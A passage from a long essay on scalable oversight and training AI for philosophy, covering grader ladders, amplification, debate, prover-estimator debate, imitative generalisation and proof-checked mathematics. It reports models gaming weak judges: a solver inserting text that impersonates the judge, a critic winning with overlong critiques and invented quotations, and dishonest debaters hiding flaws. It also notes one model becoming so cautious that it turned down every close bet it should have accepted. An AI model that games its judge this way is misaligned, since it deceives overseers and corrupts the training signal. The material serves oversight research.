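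In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used written principles, without a grader or labelled answers, to train models to avoid gambling for large amounts of money while still accepting clearly worthwhile bets. The principles included a formula for how much to value money, under which a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38. One copy of a model had these principles in its prompt. A second copy, without them, answered open-ended questions about risky decisions and learned to give its words the same probabilities that the first copy gave them.

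They compared this with training on worked answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, then changed the form of the test questions, for instance by hiding the decision inside a longer task. On two Qwen models, the best version trained from principles made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for models trained on labelled examples. This comparison somewhat favours the principles because it uses the best of twelve sets. On two Gemma models, training on examples worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down every close bet it should have accepted.

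Some of these results suggest that principles can carry over to unfamiliar questions better than examples do, which a developer would want for philosophy. But Dhoot and colleagues could measure success because their formula gives the correct choice for every bet. If a developer wrote "accept the theory with the strongest arguments", the model would still have to work out which theory that is. If the principle named the theory, the model would only learn the developer's opinion.

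Training on principles also changed the models' philosophical views in ways nobody asked for. Dhoot and colleagues tested the models on problems like Newcomb's, where evidential decision theory recommends taking one box and causal decision theory recommends taking both. Agreement with the evidential theory fell somewhat in all four models, and agreement with the causal theory rose in three. The researchers think this shift suits a cautious agent. But the models had learned an attitude to money from the training rather than a new argument about the boxes, so the change isn't evidence for two-boxing.

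### A ladder of graders

People can supply ratings and rubrics only for arguments they can judge. To go further, Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers first grade AI systems on how well they do philosophy, and developers use the grades to produce systems somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At every step, the graders assess how well a system reasons rather than whether they agree with its conclusions.

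The plan assumes that graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher whose work many people can recognise as excellent although they couldn't have written it. A reader of the Forethought newsletter replied that this assumption is "not at all obvious".

Judging an argument often involves producing one, because the grader has to look for the best objection to it. If she finds none, the argument may be sound, or the objection may be too hard for her to find. She may also recognise that Parfit is a better philosopher than she is without knowing which of his conclusions are right. One proposal for helping her is debate between AI systems, since an opponent would have a reason to point out any flaw.

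Even if every generation can judge the next one fairly well, small errors in taste might add up. A simple model makes the possibilities clearer. Suppose graders overrate a certain kind of argument, such as one that is elegant but ignores difficult cases, and let eₙ be the amount by which generation n overrates it on a scale from 0 to 1. Each generation inherits the previous error, corrects a share c of it, and adds a new error b:

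$$e_n=(1-c)\,e_{n-1}+b$$

In the first column of results below, each new error is equally likely to be an underrating or an overrating, with a typical size of 0.05 and no correction. The errors partly cancel, so their typical total is 0.05√n. In the other two columns, each generation adds an error of 0.05 in the same direction, first with no correction and then with c = 0.2.

| Generation | Random errors | Same direction, no correction | Same direction, 20% corrected |
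|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Errors in the same direction eventually lead graders to give full marks to worthless arguments of this kind, unless something corrects them. Correction keeps the total error from exceeding b/c, which is 0.25 here. The ladder's success therefore depends on whether successive graders tend to share a bias and whether better reasoning removes old mistakes faster than training adds new ones.

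There is some evidence of a shared bias. The original Qwen model gave especially generous ratings to bad critiques written by language models, and on the ladder every grader after the first is a model reading another model's work. There is also some evidence that checking again corrects errors. In the test with 52 critiques, the difference between Emery Cooper's ratings and the group's final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077 after she rechecked most of them, before any discussion. She could also see the best model judges' ratings, but felt that this helped much less than rechecking. Both results cover a single step, so neither shows what would happen over many generations.

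Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different graders at each stage and trusting them where they agree. As with a vote among labellers, this wouldn't remove shared mistakes, which are likely if the graders learned from the same earlier models. Bentham's Bulldog also considers that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, so greater competence might never lead to a single answer. The reply is that someone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, and someone competent enough in philosophy may likewise see that some moral theories are true.

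Biologists became confident in evolution by studying fossils, living species and, later, genes, as well as by reasoning more carefully. The Forethought reader who questioned the ladder's assumption argues that moral progress, too, comes mostly from experience of the world. If so, a series of graders that only read one another's arguments would lack the kind of evidence people have used to correct their mistakes.

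Researchers could test the first few rungs of the ladder with the existing dataset. They would train one judge on human ratings, train a second on the first judge's ratings of new critiques, and continue for ten generations. They would compare each judge's ratings with new human ratings, separately for critiques written by people and by models. If the error levelled off, as in the last column of the table, that would be a good reason to try a longer ladder. But the test could only use critiques that people can rate, and the ladder is supposed to continue to critiques they can't.

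## Breaking questions into parts and using debate

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise answers they couldn't judge unaided. Many of these methods have AI systems divide a hard question into parts that a person can judge. For example, someone who couldn't assess a thousand-page proof may still be able to check that one line follows from the line before it. This approach works only if somebody can find suitable parts and a person can judge them reliably. Both are difficult in philosophy, where the smallest parts of a question may be intuitions that people don't share.

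### A person with a team of assistants

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model to copy what a person can do with the model's help. Suppose a person has to compare two designs for a city's transport system. She asks which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model answer these questions separately, and she combines their answers into a verdict. The developer then trains the model to give that verdict directly, so the person has better assistants for the next question.

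Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person receives a question and asks a fixed number of sub-questions. A copy of the model answers each one, and the person then answers the original question.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict the person's sub-questions and final answers.
3. The second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the main model's help.
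4. The main model learns to reproduce these answers by supervised learning.

At first the main model answers at random, so it learns only the answers the person can give without help. She can then use those to answer slightly harder questions. If this continues to work, the model will approximate a very large team of people who each handle a small part of the problem. This is still a form of imitation, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the basic version imitative amplification, but the label is now what a person would say with a great deal of help.

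Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a simple program in place of the person. In one task, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where an item would be after up to 63 shuffles. For 60 shuffles, the program would split the question into where the item goes after 30 and where an item in that position goes after 30 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The program had to provide between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

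Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether people can divide up realistic questions. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does at least slightly better than one copy alone. This is plausible for a transport system, where people already know the main considerations, but less so when the answer depends on an idea nobody has had yet. For example, someone testing the definition of knowledge as justified true belief could ask the copies for a counterexample, but most of the difficulty is in thinking of one like the stopped clock.

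Combining the answers also involves value judgements, such as how to weigh present costs against distant ones. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these judgements from the way people combine answers, but if people do this badly, the model will learn to do it badly too.

### How errors add up

Dividing a question into many parts creates more opportunities for mistakes. If a conclusion is right only when 100 sub-answers are all right, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance. The table gives the chance that every sub-answer is right:

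| Accuracy of each sub-answer | 10 sub-answers | 100 sub-answers | 1,000 sub-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the shuffling task. Answers at each level of difficulty were slightly less accurate than answers one level below, because each depended on several of those easier answers being right.

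A developer could have three copies of the model answer each sub-question and take the majority answer. If the copies' mistakes were independent, this would raise the accuracy of each sub-answer from 99% to 99.97% and the chance that all 100 are right from 37% to 97%. But copies of one model are likely to share mistakes.

Many conclusions can still be right when some of the claims supporting them are wrong. For example, one transport design might still be better than another even if one cost estimate were wrong. Philosophical arguments often tolerate fewer errors, since a deductive argument fails to establish its conclusion if any premise it needs is false.

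### Choosing between two answers

Ought's method, factored evaluation, uses sub-questions to decide which of two proposed answers is better. A developer can then reward the model that gave the better one. Stuhlmüller illustrated the method with Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. In the example, experts have read an article about the project, and a judge who hasn't read it must decide whether the project could have worked. The two proposed answers are that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it, and that the approach had fundamental problems.

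Both sound plausible to someone who knows nothing about the project, so the judge asks further questions:

1. She asks for the best argument for one answer over the other. An expert replies that the television programme *MythBusters* proved it is possible to build a boat from pykrete.
2. She asks how strong this argument is. One expert calls it strong, and another says there are claims that refute it, such as that the presenters doubted the method would work at full scale.
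3. She asks whether that claim would refute the argument if it were true, and learns that it would.
4. She asks whether the claim is true. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof. The other quotes a passage saying that the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier.

The second quotation clearly answers the last question, so the judge can work back up and reject the argument from *MythBusters* without reading the whole article.

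In Ought's experiments, one expert tried to be accurate and the other tried to trick the judge. Stuhlmüller gave no success rate in his talk, so the Habakkuk example explains how the method is supposed to work but does not show how often it works. He said it had taken about six months to arrive at this design, and he hoped to have fairly conclusive evidence for limited sets of questions within a year or so. *Ought*, LessWrong's list of posts about the organisation, includes an update on the experiments from January 2020 and, by 2022, posts about Elicit, Ought's research assistant based on language models.

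### Two models and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two models compete to persuade a human judge. Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. After training, a model can answer questions without debating.

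In an example from Irving and colleagues, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a complete comparison of the two places, because each model tries to raise the point most damaging to the other's case. The method depends on whether, in their words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

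Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a question that would take a judge a long time to answer alone. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, with 15 up to 50 and 11 above 50. Bob says the second count is wrong. Alice then splits the range from 51 to 100 in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob points to the half with the wrong count. They continue until Alice has to claim that a particular number, such as 91, is prime. The judge sees that 91 is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. This takes at most seven divisions for the numbers up to 100, and about 20 for the numbers up to a million.

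Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice can win the debate on question q if:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\dots\;\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1$$

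In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H decides in her favour. The problems that a judge can settle in this way depend on the length of the debate:

| What the judge does | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Answers alone | P, the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time |
| Checks one statement from Alice | NP, the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time |
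| Hears a debate whose length can grow polynomially with the question | PSPACE, the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in many board games of limited length. A novice can judge a debate about the best move in such a game by watching two experts play it out and counting the score. Iterated amplification can in theory solve the same class of problems, because PSPACE is also the class of problems that a procedure can solve by repeatedly dividing a question to a polynomial depth.

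The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the problem is precisely defined, and that the judge is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem and always applies its rule correctly. It doesn't show that a person is a good enough judge for any particular question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that certifying an answer is different from learning to produce one, so the theorem doesn't show that training would result in a model that solves these problems.

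Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In a debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and use the one that worked best. Committing to a claim mattered, since the honest player won only 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. However, neither player could lie about a pixel, while a language model can make false statements about anything, including its evidence.

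### Debates about hidden stories and visible answers

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between the answers. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. In half of the consultancies, they assigned the model the wrong answer.

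| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the most convincing one, model judges became more accurate. Doing the same with consultants made the judges less accurate. This is encouraging because it suggests that persuasive ability helped the debater arguing for the true answer more than the one arguing for the false answer. But the debaters could prove many of their claims by quoting the story, so the gain may come mostly from giving judges evidence they lacked.

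*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended these tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the 2024 study found weak effects, or none, when judges could see the same information as the debaters. They also argue that consultancy is an artificially weak comparison if the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen. In their experiments, a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. In debates, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The problems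 were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples.

The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions:

| Debater | Judge | Problems | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
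| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. In the other three pairs, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving wrong solutions teaches a model to write convincing but wrong answers.

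Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Five critic-judge pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are worrying for philosophy. Nobody can measure whether a critic is better than the judge at recognising the correct view of Newcomb's problem, and the judge may have no way to check the critic's main claim.

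### Training models to debate

Judging debates between existing models doesn't show what happens when models learn to win them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on difficult mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model played both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six favoured Alice, for example, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy, but not to train the model.

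| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the automatic check. The gain in peak accuracy was only about 2 points, but the difference grew later in training. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell while her rewards kept rising. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did so almost every time. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters most when there is no answer key to show when training should stop.

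Bob learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, he wrote very long criticisms and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable but made no difference with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues think models will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also cite concurrent training experiments by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

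In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. Bob improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained directly to do so. A model that can recognise a correct answer may therefore be unable to convince a weaker judge of it. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective questions, which have no fixed answer.

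### Flaws that neither side can find

In a debate, the judge may have to check only one disputed step out of 100. If she judges that step with 99% accuracy, her mistakes do not compound as they do when all 100 sub-answers must be right. But this requires the opponent to find the faulty step. A dishonest debater can hide a mistake so well that neither side can locate it, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

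*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know that her claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which. If he guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right range. His chance of guessing correctly in all of five such rounds is one in 100,000.

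In this case the judge could run the quick test herself. But no such test exists for an argument about ethics, and Bob might be convinced that the argument fails without being able to say where.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers protocols in which a debater with limited computing time can expect to do better by arguing for the correct answer. But, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, those debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid this by letting Bob say how likely each part is to be true without finding the flaw:

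1. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives his initial probability that it is right.
2. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob says how likely every combination of true and false parts is.
3. Alice chooses a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They divide that part in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

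Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and the size of the reward depends on the size of the error. Bob is in error when his probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next or disagree with the person's final judgement.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while being certain that one of them is false. Suppose a person could check the range that Alice chooses. Alice can't find the false claim either, so if she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

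Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always do well enough to be worth rewarding if she can correctly answer every part of the question that might come up and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some reasonably small number ρ. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover from doing that well on average. A July 2026 version of the proof corrects a mistake in the original definition of stability.

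For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the mistakes are related. If an argument needs all 100 of its premises to be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each premise puts no limit on the chance that the conclusion is wrong.

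A high ρ also makes training slow, because the number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10. Alice also has to use only a few parts at a time, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. Finally, training has to reach an equilibrium in which Bob responds almost as well as possible to Alice's strategy.

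If an honest prover can find only an unstable argument, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an unstable false one. This precaution is sensible but may exclude many philosophical arguments, which often rely on every premise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims, which have the same problem, to an automatic proof checker instead, but philosophy has no equivalent.

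### Is it wrong to use pigs in medical experiments?

The question about pigs is a good test of these methods because it has many parts that evidence can settle. Suppose the experiment would test a new heart valve. A person using any of the three procedures might divide the question like this:

| Part of the question | Can a judge settle it? |
|---|---|
| How much pain do the pigs show, and how well do painkillers work? | Largely, from veterinary records and studies |
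| How likely is the valve to save people's lives? | Roughly, from the results of similar research |
| Could researchers learn the same thing without animals? | Largely, by comparing the available methods |
| If needless suffering is wrong and this suffering is needless, does it follow that causing it is wrong? | Yes, by checking the logic |
| How much does a pig's suffering count compared with a person's? | No, this is a disputed intuition |
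| May we harm one creature as a means of saving another? | No, this is a disputed intuition |
| How should we combine the other answers? | No, a utilitarian would weigh them and a defender of animal rights might let one of them decide |

For a utilitarian, the disputed weight alone can determine the verdict. Suppose the debaters establish that the experiment would cause 2,000 days of suffering for pigs and prevent 500 days of equally intense suffering for people. If a pig's day of suffering counts for w times as much as a person's, the experiment reduces suffering overall only if 2,000w is less than 500, or w is below 0.25. Two judges who accepted both numbers would still reach opposite verdicts if one thought w was 0.1 and the other thought it was 0.5.

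The debaters could argue about the weight as well. Bob might say that pigs count for less because they can't reason as people can. Alice could reply that human infants can't either, and that we don't think their pain matters less. Bob might then say that infants belong to a species whose adults can reason. The judge has to decide whether that difference is relevant, so the questions end with another intuition rather than with a quotation from the article, as they did in the Habakkuk example.

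There is still a good case for using debate. Many people's views about experiments on animals rest partly on factual mistakes or on principles they wouldn't apply elsewhere, and an opposing debater has a reason to point this out. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified, so a model doesn't have to pretend the question has a clear answer. And if the right answer depends on what people would accept after reflection, hearing the best objections to each view reasonably approximates that reflection.

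One objection is that debate would mainly teach models what their judges already believe. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already hold, and a single line of argument may be a poor way to weigh many considerations at once. Debaters could also exploit the effect of presentation order on moral judgements, and telling the judge about this effect might not remove it.

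The theory doesn't answer this objection, because it treats the judge's decisions on the smallest claims as correct. If a judge is wrong about whether species matters, the final verdict will reflect her mistake even if the debate is perfect.

Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether judges settle on a view as a debate goes on. If each new statement about pigs changed a judge's mind, the debate wouldn't be working. But a stable view can still be wrong, and two judges might become more confident of opposite conclusions.

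Debate seems most useful here if developers reward models for conditional answers, such as "the experiment is justified on utilitarian grounds if a pig's suffering counts for less than a quarter of a person's." Judges who disagree about how much a pig's suffering counts could still agree on whether the facts and logic support that answer. A hospital deciding whether to approve the experiment would still have to choose how much weight to give the pig's suffering, or reject the utilitarian approach.

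## Learning to reason on checkable questions and applying it to others

After a debate about experiments on pigs, the judge still has to rely on her own view of how much a pig's suffering counts. A developer might improve such views indirectly, by finding a way of reasoning that works well on questions with known answers. People or models could then apply it to questions without known answers.

### Searching for a guide that people can read

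Paul Christiano proposed imitative generalisation in response to his worry about inaccessible information. In ordinary fine-tuning, the network's inductive bias determines how it extends the labels to new questions. Under Christiano's proposal, people extend the labels themselves, using a guide to what the labelled data show.

Suppose a developer has photographs of dogs labelled by breed, and every husky in them is standing on snow. In a second, unlabelled set, some huskies are standing on grass, and the available labellers can't name the breeds. A network trained on the first set might learn to recognise huskies by their wolf-like appearance or by white pixels in the bottom half of the picture. Both rules fit the labels, but a person would find the first far more plausible.

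Imitative generalisation uses this sense of plausibility to score each possible guide z:

$$\text{score}(z)=\log P(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y\mid x,z)$$

Here D is the labelled set, and P(z) is how probable people think the guide is before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepted the guide would give to label y for photograph x. By Bayes' rule, the guide with the highest score is the one that people should consider most probable after seeing all the labels. These are invented scores for three guides and 100 labelled photographs:

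| Guide | P(z) | log P(z) | Probability of each label | Sum of logs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are big, thick-coated dogs resembling wolves | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.95 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| Huskies are dogs in pictures with a white lower half | 0.000001 | −13.8 | 0.98 | −2.0 | −15.8 |
| Huskies are small dogs with short legs | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.60 | −51.1 | −55.7 |

The first guide wins even though the second fits the labels slightly better. But if the developer adds more photographs of the same kind, each one favours the second guide by ln(0.98/0.95) ≈ 0.031, so the second guide overtakes the first after about 300 photographs. To prevent this, the search would have to find a more detailed description of huskies that fits the labels as well as the snow does.

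The whole procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various guides are and which labels each guide implies for particular photographs. Models learn to predict these judgements.
2. A search program uses the models to look for the guide with the highest score. People keep judging guides similar to the current best one, so that the models' predictions stay accurate.
3. People read the winning guide and use it to label a random sample of the new photographs.
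4. A final model learns from this sample and labels the rest.

The same-distribution assumption holds in the last step because the sample comes from the same set as the remaining photographs. The final model doesn't have to infer on its own how huskies on snow relate to huskies on grass. It can still make rare mistakes that the sample is too small to reveal.

### Why a good guide is hard to write and judge

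A short text can describe a husky, but people learn to recognise breeds more easily from pictures than from words. It is less clear how anyone could write down what a model has learned about protein folding. One alternative is to use a neural network as the guide, with notes explaining what its parts do, such as which unit detects ears and which detects fur. People could then run the network without following every calculation.

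The notes might be wrong, though. If they described a snow detector as a husky detector, the network would still label the original photographs correctly, so people would have to catch the mistake by noticing that the detector responds to pictures with no ears, fur or tail. To match an ordinary network's accuracy, the guide might have to be about as complicated as that network, which would make such mistakes hard to find.

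Searching for a guide is also harder than training a network, because gradient descent can't adjust text in small steps the way it adjusts parameters. People could write some guides, and a model could learn to propose similar ones.

People would then have to judge guides that may contain thousands of claims. Even if the claims were independent and each were 99% likely to be true, a guide that long would almost certainly contain a mistake, as with long lists of sub-answers. Real claims aren't independent, so a person would also need to know how they fit together, and checking them in pairs isn't enough.

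For example, three claims about one roll of a four-sided die could be that it shows 1 or 2, that it shows 1 or 3, and that it shows 2 or 3. Any two of these claims have a one-in-four chance of both being true, but all three can't be true together. If we change the third claim to "it shows 1", each pair still has a one-in-four chance of being true together, but now all three claims do too. Someone who examined only pairs couldn't tell which set of three claims can all be true.

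### What the guide could contribute to philosophy

Now suppose the labelled questions are about science, medicine and past events, and the new questions are about ethics. Two guides might agree on everything except that one adds utilitarianism and the other adds a theory of strict rights. Since the labels don't depend on either theory, both guides give every label the same probability. The difference between their scores is then:

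$$\text{score}(z_{\text{util}})-\text{score}(z_{\text{rights}})=\log P(z_{\text{util}})-\log P(z_{\text{rights}})$$

The search would therefore select whichever theory people found more plausible to begin with, no matter how many labels the developer collected. Adding moral judgements to the labelled set would bring back the human mistakes and disagreements the method was supposed to avoid.

The method could still help with the factual side of moral questions. A guide based on all the available veterinary research might change what people think about experiments on pigs, even if it contained no moral claims. If the right answer depends on what people would accept after learning the relevant facts, this would be progress. But the method would be unlikely to win acceptance for a theory that people wrongly found implausible even after learning the facts.

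### Rewards from a proof checker

Verifiable rewards remove human judgement from the training signal. In mathematics, the reward can be based on Lean, a programming language in which people or models write proofs as code. A program then checks whether every step follows from the ones before it.

During training, a model attempts many proofs, and the developer rewards the ones that the program accepts. If 1% of attempts succeed, 200 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. If only 0.01% succeed, the chance is 2%, so the model will usually have nothing to learn from. The developer therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve.

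### Open mathematical problems in 2026

AI systems have only recently become able to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the model had found existing papers that contained the solutions, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains.

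By August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had reported ten new results, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. According to Quartz (2026), the accompanying Lean proofs left no steps unproved. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that these came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, or about one published group for every eleven problems. OpenAI reportedly published only the results it considered significant enough, so this ratio isn't quite a success rate.

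Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Lean proofs were available for only about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is worried about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

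The first errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

One of the October manuscripts contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In late November, the proof was still unverified, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting. A number theorist who had found the result useful doubted that anyone yet understood the proof.

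The Riemann hypothesis was an open problem until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups behind Lean and its main mathematical library ran several independent checking programs and certified both the statement and the proof. They ran the checks on an isolated copy of the proof so that harmful code in the original files couldn't interfere.

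Even when Lean works perfectly, it confirms only that a proof establishes the claim written at the top of a file. People have to confirm that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Alpöge published no readable version of the proof because a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. The result may be certain without anyone being able to explain why it is true.

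A written proof can also differ from its Lean version. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof contains a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. But readers couldn't rely on the Lean check to confirm the paper's argument.

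These results show that models can go beyond the answers in their training data, at least with some human help. For example, Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. The results don't show how much verifiable rewards contributed, because the models also learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining.

### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

A proof checker could help with philosophy directly by confirming that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. But someone would first have to translate the argument into code, and much of the philosophical difficulty is in the translation. For example, a program couldn't confirm that the code's definition of "needless suffering" matches what people mean by it.

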